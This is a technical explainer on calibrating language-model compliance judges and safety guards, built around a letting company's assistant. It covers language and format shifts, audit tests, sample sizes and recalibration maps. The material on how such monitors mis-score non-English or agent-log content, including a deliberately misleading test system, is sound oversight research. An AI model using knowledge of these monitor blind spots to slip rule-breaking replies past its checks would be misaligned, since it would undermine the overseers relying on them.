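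For harmful content, larger models may even be easier to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that responses from the smaller generators were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones. One possible reason is that small models write muddled responses that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply, though the study didn't test this. For compliance with a company's rule, the effect could go either way. A more capable assistant might keep so clearly to general information that its responses are easy to judge, or it might work a recommendation into a paragraph that reads like general information. The company can't tell which from the new model's benchmark results, because those measure how well the model solves problems, not how it would break this particular rule.

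## How calibration changes with the language, the subject and the rule

Suppose the letting company keeps its assistant and its judge but starts serving tenants in Spanish. The company calibrated the judge on English replies only. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured how a change like this affects models' confidence. They tested 25 open-weight decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. The models answered the same items in English and in translation, so harder questions in one language can't explain the results.

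Every model was less accurate in all 13 other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
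| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

For the last column, the researchers found the confidence level above which 95% of each model's English answers were right, then applied the same cut-off to the other languages. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% in English to 10% in Tamil, even though the models' confidence in English exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 points.

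The loss in Spanish is small, but a recalibration map can't undo all of it. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.863 on the Spanish items compared with 0.892 on the English ones. Keeping 95% accuracy meant accepting only 78% of the models' answers in Spanish, compared with 86% in English.

The effect of language also depends on the task. The models recognized the topic of a text almost equally well in every language. When they judged whether a request was harmful, accuracy fell by 4.7 points and confidence by 1.5. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 9.8 points and confidence by 4.0. A compliance judge has to work out what a reply implies for a particular tenant, so its losses are likely to be closer to those on the last two tasks than to those on topic recognition. The worst safety result was in Swahili,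 where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. However, one toxicity benchmark behind that figure is a poor guide, because the models matched its labels only 57% of the time even in English.

An average can also be far from the result for a particular judge. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

### What multilingual studies of judges measure

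Studies of judges that grade other models' outputs rarely report calibration by language, and few are multilingual at all. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on language-model judges in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, and only 33 of them used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade responses to harmful requests in ten languages. On a sample of 300, its verdicts on whether a response was safe matched those of two human evaluators 93% to 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 to 0.83 overall and 0.96 in a separate check on English. This is good agreement, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate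 for several languages and may have missed meaning lost in translation. A company also can't tell from agreement on verdicts whether a judge's score of 0.80 means an 80% probability.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) measured consistency by showing four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Switching away from English changed the preferred answer in 10.7% to 14.4% of cases. All four judges were most accurate in English, but they showed no general preference for English answers.

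A company also has to decide whether to translate the judge's instructions. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, measured the calibration of ten small open models rating the correctness of their own answers. Translating only the rating instruction, with the answers unchanged, changed ECE by up to 4 percentage points. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

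Translating a judge's prompt can raise or lower its scores, depending on the judge. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, gave four judges instructions and a grading guide in the language of the text they were grading. For the same texts, this raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, compared with English instructions. These were quality scores rather than probabilities, but a translated prompt needs a new calibration, as any reworded prompt does.

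### Guards that react to the language itself

Safety guards offer the clearest example of a score responding to language instead of content. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard that screens user requests. Its developers at first translated only the harmful half of the training data, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmless examples as well. The table gives error rates for the smaller of the two released models.

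| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The developers conclude that the guard flags too many harmless requests in every group, but they compare these figures with a 4.3% false alarm rate from a different set of English tests. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic are about level with the English row of the same table, so script alone no longer explains much. The overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark. If the table uses that benchmark, its "Indic" row covers only Hindi and its "Southeast Asian" row only Thai. The developers blame limited training data in these languages.

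These are error rates at a fixed threshold, not calibration errors, but they affect how likely a flagged request is to be harmful. If half the requests in each language were harmful, 82% of flagged English requests would be harmful, compared with 58% of flagged requests in the Indic group.

Guards' accuracy at recognizing implicit harm also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested guards on implicitly hateful texts and, for contrast, harmless ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged across languages from 0.54 to 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and from 0.54 to 0.87 for PolyGuard, where guessing would score 0.50. Individual native speakers scored between 0.70 and 0.99.

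When a guard's errors vary by language, they are easy to mistake for differences in the generator. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the guard Llama-Guard-3-1B labelled none of 75 responses to English prompts unsafe, but 35 of 375 responses to the same prompts in five other languages. The paper concludes that the generator's safety training is weaker outside English. That may be right, but nobody checked the guard's labels, and a false alarm rate of 9% outside English would produce the same result.

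The actual rate of rule-breaking differs between languages, and it is sometimes highest in English. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English. A company therefore can't assume that its assistant will break the rule more often in Spanish, or correct the Spanish scores on that assumption.

### Translated tests

The cheapest way to test a judge in Spanish is to have a language model translate the labelled English replies. Du and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of translation by giving their models the same items translated by people and by a language model. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On the sentence-inference test, average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on machine translations and 81.2% on human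 ones. In Vietnamese, the models were overconfident by 8.2 points on the human translations and by 2.4 on the machine translations.

Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for these models. Machine-translated tests would then understate the loss in accuracy. But human translations can contain errors, which would make the loss look larger than it is. Yeom and colleagues audited a professionally translated exam benchmark and found major defects in up to 10 of 24 items per language, including fractions that had turned into dates. The true loss could lie between the estimates from machine and human translations. For Spanish, accuracy on the inference test was nearly the same with machine translations (86.8%) as with human ones (86.4%).

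Neither kind of translation contains what people would have written in the language themselves. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), native speakers wrote 391 test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. LionGuard 2 classified 70.6% of them correctly, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety classified 72.6% correctly. The writers were trying to trick the classifiers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of language. The letting company can more easily have a Spanish-speaking lawyer label some of the real Spanish replies its assistant produces every day.

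### One threshold for English and Spanish

Suppose the lawyers label 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish replies. To keep the arithmetic simple, the judge gives only two scores, 0.10 and 0.60, and the company flags everything above 0.50. In English, the judge scores replies containing the word "should" too high, even when the phrase is "tenants should keep their receipts". In Spanish, the assistant often gives advice indirectly, as in "convendría reclamar la fianza" ("it would be advisable to claim the deposit back"), and the judge misclassifies this as general information.

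| | English | Spanish | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among replies scored 0.60 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Violations among replies scored 0.10 | 10 of 700 (1%) | 150 of 900 (17%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |
| False alarms among compliant replies | 150 of 840 (18%) | 10 of 760 (1%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |
| Misses among violations | 10 of 160 (6%) | 150 of 240 (63%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
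| Calibration error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated on the pooled replies, but its calibration error is 0.09 in each language separately, with scores too high in English and too low in Spanish. English-speaking tenants get most of the false alarms, and the judge misses nearly two thirds of the Spanish violations.

A separate recalibration map for Spanish would turn 0.60 into 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.17. The new scores would be calibrated, but 0.17 is still below the threshold, so the judge would miss the same 150 violations. To catch them, the company would have to also review the low-scoring Spanish replies or get a judge that detects indirect advice.

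Du and colleagues' results suggest that the real difference between English and Spanish will usually be smaller than this, but pooling affects their figures too. When they calculated ECE for each type of task and averaged the results, English had an error of 7.2% and Tamil 9.5%. When they pooled all the items in each language first, English had 5.2% and the other 13 languages averaged 4.1%, so English went from looking better calibrated to looking worse. Pooling lets errors on different tasks cancel, and the mix of tests also varies by language.

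*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar problem with small classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Classifiers trained on English kept much of their ability to rank questions in other languages, but the same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages. According to the study, these errors can partly cancel when averaged.

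### New formats and new rules

A familiar violation can also appear in a format that is new to the judge. If the company lets its assistant send emails, the assistant may email a tenant advising them to sue, and the judge would see that advice in a log of tool calls instead of a chat. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of change from a change in content, such as a new subject or a new type of harm.

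They tested guards on agent logs (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy for the guard to apply (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The table gives each guard's ECE.

| Guard | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
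| Qwen3Guard 4B | Prompts and responses | 35.0% | 37.6% | 15.4% |
| AgentDoG | Agent logs | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard | Policy violations | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| DynaGuard | User-defined policies | 22.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

On four benchmarks of ordinary responses, the small Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2.1% and 9.3%. Its ECE on the new formats was several times larger. It also missed most violations in two of those formats, with an F1 of 9.8% on agent logs and 4.3% on PolicyGuardBench, compared with at least 65% on ordinary responses. Training a judge on a format doesn't guarantee good calibration on it. AgentDoG had the best F1 on agent logs, 71.1%, but an ECE of 33.6%.

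UniGuard is the small Qwen3Guard with further training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases and presented each in up to five formats: a user's prompt, a response, a longer conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents working together. One part of the training teaches the guard to represent the same case similarly in every format, and another adjusts its confidence. If the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 when advice to sue appears in a chat, but 0.50 and 0.40 when it appears in two kinds of log, the target for the chat version is the average of the other two, 0.45, so training lowers the guard's confidence there. Training penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a person can still review an uncertain case.

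The confidence training greatly improved UniGuard's calibration but had almost no effect on how well it classified. Without it, F1 on the three benchmarks stayed within about two points, while ECE rose to 26.4%, 38.1% and 25.4%. Using temperature scaling instead, fitted on held-out examples from UniGuard's own dataset, helped less and left ECE at 22.4%, 20.7% and 12.3%. A temperature fitted to a company's existing examples may therefore only partly correct calibration on a new format.

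It is less clear what happens to calibration when the rule is new. Pham and colleagues count an unfamiliar written policy as a new format, but for a compliance judge, the policy determines what counts as a violation. UniGuard's low errors on the two policy benchmarks are encouraging, though the researchers don't claim it is robust to entirely new subjects, tools or policies. Afrin and Shihab tested calibration across eight subject domains, but for judgments of whether answers were correct, not whether rules were broken.

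A company's own rule may also have little to do with harm. If the letting company forbids its assistant to promise repair dates, "the plumber will come on Tuesday" breaks the rule, although a safety guard isn't designed to flag it. The lawyers' labels for legal advice don't record which replies contain such promises, so they can't be used to check whether the judge's scores for the new rule are accurate.

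## Testing an existing calibration on a new model's outputs

Suppose the letting company fitted a recalibration map on labelled replies from its old assistant and has now replaced that assistant. The lawyers have to label some of the new assistant's replies to find out whether the map still works. They need far fewer labels than they would to fit a new calibration curve, but a small sample rules out only large errors.

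### From new labels to a decision

The company first freezes the judge's model version, its prompt and the recalibration map, because the audit tests all three together.

The company then draws a random audit sample from the new assistant's replies. Before launch, it can run the new assistant on a random selection of recent tenant questions. Replies that tenants complained about are unsuitable as the sample because each reply's chance of being included is unknown. Replies from the same conversation tend to share errors, so the company should take only one from each conversation.

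The lawyers label these replies under the same written rule as before, without seeing the scores. A lawyer who sees a score of 0.90 may look harder for a violation, which would make the judge look better calibrated than it is. Mixing in some old, already labeled replies also helps. If the lawyers now label those differently, their standard has changed, and a mismatch between scores and labels may not come from the new assistant.

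A reply's residual is its label minus its corrected score. A violation with a corrected score of 0.30 has a residual of +0.70, and a compliant reply with the same score has a residual of −0.30. If 30% of replies with that score are violations, the residuals average 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0. A positive average means the scores are too low, and a negative average means they are too high.

Suppose the corrected scores of 100 audited replies add up to 12, so the company expects 12 violations, but the lawyers find 21. The mean residual is +0.09. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error of the mean is 0.35 / √100 = 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval runs from +0.02 to +0.16. The interval excludes zero, so the old map underestimates how often the new assistant breaks the rule.

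The company can now reuse the map if the interval contains only errors it can accept, refit the map on new labels, or withhold the judge's probabilities and report only the violation rate the lawyers found, 21% give or take 8 percentage points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls this last option direct auditing. Having the judge score more outputs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small set of human labels. The paper shows this for correct and incorrect answers, but it applies here too.

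Adding 0.09 to every score would be wrong. It would correct the average, but it would also turn a score of 0.95 into 1.04, and the mean doesn't show that every score is off by the same amount.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) includes the mean-residual test in a method for comparing language-model systems. A cheap judge scores every response, and a trusted but expensive source labels a small random sample of them. A recalibration map fitted to that sample then converts all the judge's scores to the scale of the trusted labels.

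The map has two stages. The first fits a smooth curve that predicts the label from the judge's score and the response's length, because judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. The second ranks the responses by that prediction and fits the best non-decreasing curve to the labels. Two responses with the same raw score can therefore get different corrected scores, so this map can change the ranking, unlike temperature or Platt scaling. A simpler version uses the score alone.

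On the labels used to fit the non-decreasing curve, the average corrected score always equals the average label, so a mean residual of zero there is not evidence of good calibration. To get residuals that do test calibration, Landesberg and Narayan split the labelled responses into five parts and predict each part with a map fitted on the other four.

For a new system, they label a sample of its responses, compute the residuals under the old map, and run a one-sample t-test of whether the mean residual is zero. A mean of zero is equivalent to the average corrected score being right for that system. If the test rejects a zero mean, the change of system may not be the only cause, because a map fitted on few labels can be inaccurate from the start. The same test works for a new time window, though a company that repeats it every week will eventually get a false alarm.

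The main benchmark used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five systems answered all of them. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B, and the calibration map was fitted using labels on its responses. The second system was the same model with a different random seed, the third had an altered system prompt, and the fourth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fifth was instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1-nano, the judge, rated each response's quality from 0 to 100.

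The three ordinary variants passed. Because there were four tests, the threshold for failure was p < 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05. The deliberately unhelpful system failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the corrected scores made it look far better than it was.

The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. GPT-5 used the same grading prompt as the judge, and both are OpenAI models, so they may make the same errors, which human labels would expose. The documentation of the current software, *CJE*, describes the study as "not human validation". The task was also to judge general quality rather than compliance, so the benchmark shows that the test can detect a gross failure, but not how often a compliance calibration stays accurate when the judged model changes.

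Landesberg and Narayan's figure for the unhelpful system is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They put its quality after correction at about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others, and conclude that the error didn't affect its last place. But if 0.48 is the result of subtracting 0.31, the uncorrected value was 0.79, level with the others or above them. The conclusion holds if 0.48 is the uncorrected value, which seems more likely.

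A second experiment is closer to compliance judging because its labels are yes or no. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that a piece of code would pass its unit tests. The calibration map came from code written by GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed.

| System | Code that passed | Change from GPT-4o | Mean residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.2 points | not given | Pass |
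| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0 | not given | Pass |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −6.5 points | −0.065 | Fail |
| Deliberately buggy system | 56.0% | −31.4 points | −0.280 | Fail |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o-mini's failure to self-preference, since the judge was rating its own code. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that the judge can barely tell working code from broken code. The residual is the same size as the fall in the pass rate, so the average corrected score didn't change. For the buggy system, the corrected score fell by about 3 points when the pass rate fell by 31. Such a judge would produce both results, and they report a Youden's J of only 0.05 for judging code.

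This also makes the passes somewhat less convincing. Both systems that passed had almost exactly GPT-4o's pass rate, so a judge that ignored the code and always answered 87.4% would have passed on them too.

The documentation reports a test with human labels on HealthBench, in which physicians decided whether responses to medical questions met particular criteria, much like checking a reply against a rule. Over 29,511 decisions, GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. With 5% of the labels used for calibration, the estimates came within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the full result. This was a single retrospective run, and it didn't test whether a calibration map fitted on one generator works on another.

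The software's worked example shows what can go wrong without an audit. It compares a current system, which has labels for 10 of its 20 responses, with a candidate that has no labels and uses the current system's map. The candidate's confidence interval is narrower (0.77 to 0.88, compared with 0.70 to 0.88) because it doesn't account for the chance that the borrowed map is wrong.

### How many labels the test needs

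The number of labels depends on the smallest bias worth detecting and on the standard deviation of the residuals. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the bias,

labels = (2.8 × standard deviation / bias)².

The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. With a standard deviation of 0.35, detecting a bias of 0.10 takes about 96 labels, and detecting a bias of 0.05 takes four times as many, about 384.

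A company can estimate the standard deviation of the residuals before it labels any of the new model's replies. The mean squared residual is the Brier score of the corrected scores, so if the map is unbiased, the standard deviation is the square root of the Brier score. For example, a Brier score of 0.1225 on held-out source replies gives a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard deviation is smaller when violations are rare. At a base rate of 5%, it is at most 0.22 for a calibrated judge, so about 150 labels will usually detect a bias of 0.05, although a bias that large would mean that violations had doubled.

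Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 audit labels for each system. With a standard deviation of 0.35, 50 labels can reliably detect a bias of 0.14, and 200 can detect 0.07. Samples of this size can catch a bias like the unhelpful system's, but they are too small to certify a violation rate to within a couple of percentage points.

A pass may only mean that the sample was small. If the true bias is 0.05 and the company labels 100 replies, the test will miss it 70% of the time. An older page for the software, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, gives an example with 48 labels, a mean error of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. It reports "PASS" and says this means the calibration is still valid. If a company's assistant breaks the rule in 5% of replies, an error of 0.06 would be larger than the rate the company is trying to measure.

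A better test sets a tolerance in advance and compares the whole interval with it. If the company can accept a bias of up to 0.05 in either direction, the map passes when the interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05, and fails when it lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and more labels are needed, as in the 48-label example. The current software has added its own "inconclusive" verdict.

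Passing this stricter test takes more labels. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and the estimate is within 1.28 standard errors of the truth 80% of the time, so 3.24 (1.96 + 1.28) replaces 2.8 in the formula.

| Bias or tolerance | Labels to detect the bias | Labels to show that any bias is within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96 | 129 |
| 0.05 | 384 | 514 |
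| 0.02 | 2,401 | 3,215 |

The last column assumes that the map is exactly right. A map with a small real bias would need more. Evidence that takes less work to collect can only count against a map. A drop in the judge's accuracy is a warning sign, and the certificate that Afrin and Shihab propose can show that a map is bad but not that it is good.

The t-test is unreliable when violations are very rare. Suppose all 50 audited replies have corrected scores near 0.02 and the map is perfect. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is a violation. If none is, the residuals are all slightly negative and nearly equal, so the standard error is tiny and the t-test rejects the map even though it is correct. The company can avoid this by calculating the standard error from the scores. It adds up p × (1 − p) over the replies, where p is the corrected score, and takes the square root. Here the expected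 count is 1 violation with a standard deviation of about 1, so finding none is consistent with a correct map.

### Errors that cancel in the mean

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean residual, even in a very large sample. Suppose the lawyers label 200 of the new assistant's replies, half with a corrected score of 0.20 and half with 0.70.

| Corrected score | Replies | Violations expected | Violations found | Mean residual |
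|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 30 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 60 | −0.10 |
| All | 200 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The company expected 90 violations and found 90, so the scores pass the mean-residual test even though every score is off by 0.10. If the company publishes the lower group, it will publish 50% more violations than it expected. The reversed scores in Afrin and Shihab's counterexample would also pass the test.

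Computing the mean residual separately in each score band solves this. At a score of 0.20, the number of violations in 100 outputs has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 4, so 10 more than expected is 2.5 standard deviations. At 0.70, 10 fewer than expected is 2.2 standard deviations. Because there are two tests, the cut-off should be stricter, at about 2.24, so only the lower band counts as a failure, and by a small margin.

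The company can test both bands at once by fitting Platt scaling to the corrected scores and checking whether the result fits the labels better than the unscaled scores do. If the corrected scores were right, the multiplier would be 1 and the added constant 0. Here the best multiplier is 0.56 and the best constant is −0.07, so the scores are too extreme. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the labels are under the scaled and unscaled scores, gives a p-value of 0.006.

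Medical statisticians check risk models in the same way when they move them to a new hospital or population, and they have found that calibration estimates from even a few hundred patients can be imprecise. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows 100 simulated calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each based on 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The individual curves still scatter widely around the diagonal. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated a model for diagnosing blood clots. With 461 patients, about 100 of whom had clots, the 95% interval for the multiplier was 0.46 wide on average, or roughly 0.77 to 1.23 around a true value of 1. Doubling the sample narrowed it only to 0.33. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) derives sample-size formulas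 for both the average error and the multiplier, so a company can plan for either.

With so little precision available, the company should use two or three bands and fix their boundaries before anyone sees the labels. Landesberg and Narayan suggest ten bands for a more demanding audit. With 200 labels, each band would have only 20, so the test could detect only biases of about 0.22 or more. Even a perfect map would fail in at least one band 40% of the time unless the company tightened the cut-off. The company should treat languages and subjects the same way as bands, because errors in different languages or subjects can also cancel out.

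One of the boundaries should be the threshold at which the company acts. Suppose it blocks every reply with a corrected score above 0.50, because it considers a wrongly blocked reply as bad as a published violation. If only 35% of the replies between 0.50 and 0.60 break the rule, blocking them is a mistake. But if those replies make up 2% of traffic and have an average score of 0.55, they move the overall mean residual by only 0.004. Labels are also noisiest near 0.50, where their standard deviation is about 0.50, so detecting a bias of 0.10 there takes 196 labels from that region alone.

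A simpler check looks only at blocked replies and compares their average corrected score with the share that are violations. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a predictor that monitors an AI agent at work and stops once it is confident that the agent will succeed or fail. The study held out each of ten models in turn, trained the predictor on the other nine, and compared the average score at the stopping point with the share of correct predictions. It excluded runs in which the predictor never reached a decision and marked groups without decisions as missing. Before a new model arrives, a company with labelled replies from several past assistants can hold out one assistant at a time in the same way to learn how much calibration usually shifts between models.

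### Sampling when few replies score high

A random sample contains few of the replies that matter most. If 500 of 10,000 replies have corrected scores above 0.50, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. The solution is to split the replies into bands by corrected score, sample at random within each band, and label a larger share of the rare band than of the others. The replies should be shuffled before they go to the lawyers, who will otherwise notice that one batch is full of likely violations.

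Suppose the company labels 100 replies from each band.

| Corrected score | Replies in traffic | Labelled | Violations expected | Violations found | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 9,500 | 100 | 3 | 5 | +0.02 |
| Above 0.50 | 500 | 100 | 75 | 60 | −0.15 |

A plain average of the 200 residuals is −0.065, which suggests that the scores are too high overall. That is wrong, because half of the sample comes from a band that holds 5% of the traffic. Each labelled reply has to count for the number of replies it represents, 95 in the lower band and 5 in the upper one:

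0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.15 = +0.0115.

The weighted mean is slightly positive. Its standard error is the square root of the sum, over the bands, of (share of traffic × standard error within the band)². Here it is 0.016, so the overall bias is indistinguishable from zero. The upper band's residual of −0.15, however, is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. A random sample with ten high-scoring replies would almost certainly have missed it.

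The best way to split the 200 labels between the bands depends on the question. For the most precise estimate of the overall bias, each band's share should be proportional to its size times its standard deviation, which puts about 176 labels in the lower band. To check whether blocked replies deserved to be blocked, most labels should go in the upper band. In both cases the lower band needs some labels, because without them violations that the judge scored low will go undetected, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

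Choosing replies by their scores doesn't in itself bias the test. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) compared sampling by predicted risk with simple random sampling. Its simulations used a medical risk model whose outcome was rare and became rarer in the new population. When the old model was right, the recalibration test kept its intended false alarm rate under both designs.

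The same weighting works whenever the company knows each reply's chance of selection. The *CJE* documentation gives the example of an archive that kept 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones. Each positive gets a weight of 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 and each negative a weight of 1 / 0.20 = 5. If the company doesn't know those chances, as with replies that the lawyers happened to save, no weighting can correct the sample.

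## Refitting the judge's scores with a small labelled sample

If the audit shows that the letting company's old recalibration map doesn't fit its new assistant, the company can use new labels from the lawyers to fit a new map. Each label pairs a raw score with a true answer, and fitting a map means finding the curve that best predicts the answers from the scores. The main decision is how flexible to make the curve, because a more flexible curve can correct more kinds of error but needs more labels.

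### Four recalibration maps

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T, and divides the score's log-odds by it:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of the score / T.

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. A T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, which suits an overconfident judge, and a T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. Software fits T by finding the value with the lowest log loss on the labelled replies. Suppose 40 replies scored 0.90 and 30 of them are violations, while another 40 scored 0.10 and 10 of them are violations. The fitted value is then T = 2, because the adjusted scores of 0.75 and 0.25 match the observed violation rates.

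Temperature scaling can't correct for a changed base rate. It divides each score's log-odds by T, and the log-odds of 0.50 are zero, so 0.50 stays fixed and no score can cross it. When violations fell from 20% to 5% of replies in the earlier example, a score of 0.80 should have become 0.46, which no temperature can produce. No single temperature fits the other scores either, since turning 0.20 into 0.05 takes a T of about 0.5, while turning 0.95 into 0.80 takes a T of about 2.1.

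Platt scaling adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds of the score + b.

The multiplier a does the work of 1/T, and b moves all the log-odds up or down together. The fall in the base rate from 20% to 5% needs exactly a = 1 and b = −1.56. Software fits both numbers by logistic regression. Suppose the judge overestimates violations at both of its scores:

| Raw score | Replies | Violations | After temperature scaling (T = 2.27) | After Platt scaling (a = 0.67, b = −1.47) |
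|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 2 (5%) | 0.275 | 0.05 |

With the best temperature, the company still expects 40 violations when there are 22. Platt scaling matches both groups exactly because it fits two numbers, which is always enough when there are only two scores and the higher one has more violations.

Some packages apply Platt scaling to the log-odds and others to the probability. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, compares a log-odds version with the scikit-learn version, which uses the probability. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) also defines Platt scaling on the probability. The log-odds version returns the judge's scores unchanged when a = 1 and b = 0. No choice of a and b does this in the probability version, so it will slightly distort the scores of a judge that was already calibrated.

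Beta calibration allows the two ends of the scale to need different corrections:

corrected log-odds = a × ln(s) − d × ln(1 − s) + c,

where s is the score and a, d and c are fitted. When a and d are equal, this is Platt scaling. Near 0 the first term dominates, and near 1 the second does. With a = 1, d = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.74 while 0.10 stays at about 0.10. That would suit a judge that is too sure when it sees a violation but accurate when it sees none. Platt scaling could match those two values, but it would then raise a score of 0.01 to about 0.02, which beta calibration leaves at 0.01.

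Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. Suppose the lawyers label ten replies at each of four scores, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and find 1, 4, 2 and 7 violations. The share of violations drops from 40% to 20% between the middle two scores, so the algorithm merges them and gives both their joint share, 30%. The corrected scores are 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70. Replies with raw scores of 0.30 and 0.60 are therefore no longer ranked against each other.

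This flexibility is dangerous at the ends of the scale. If 5% of the lowest-scoring replies break the rule and the sample contains 20 such replies, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is a violation. Isotonic regression would then give all replies with these scores a violation probability of exactly 0, and the first violation among them would make the log loss infinite. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a conventional classifier. By the paper's measure, confidence was risky on 11 datasets after isotonic regression, compared with 6 before any correction and 3 after Platt scaling. A new assistant's replies may also score outside the range of the labelled sample. The scikit-learn version of isotonic regression gives these replies the value at the nearest end of the fitted curve, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes.

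All four maps use only the score as input, so a company may still need separate maps for English and Spanish. A map that never decreases also can't correct a judge whose higher scores go with fewer violations. Isotonic regression, for example, would then give every reply the same probability.

### Maps carried to a new domain

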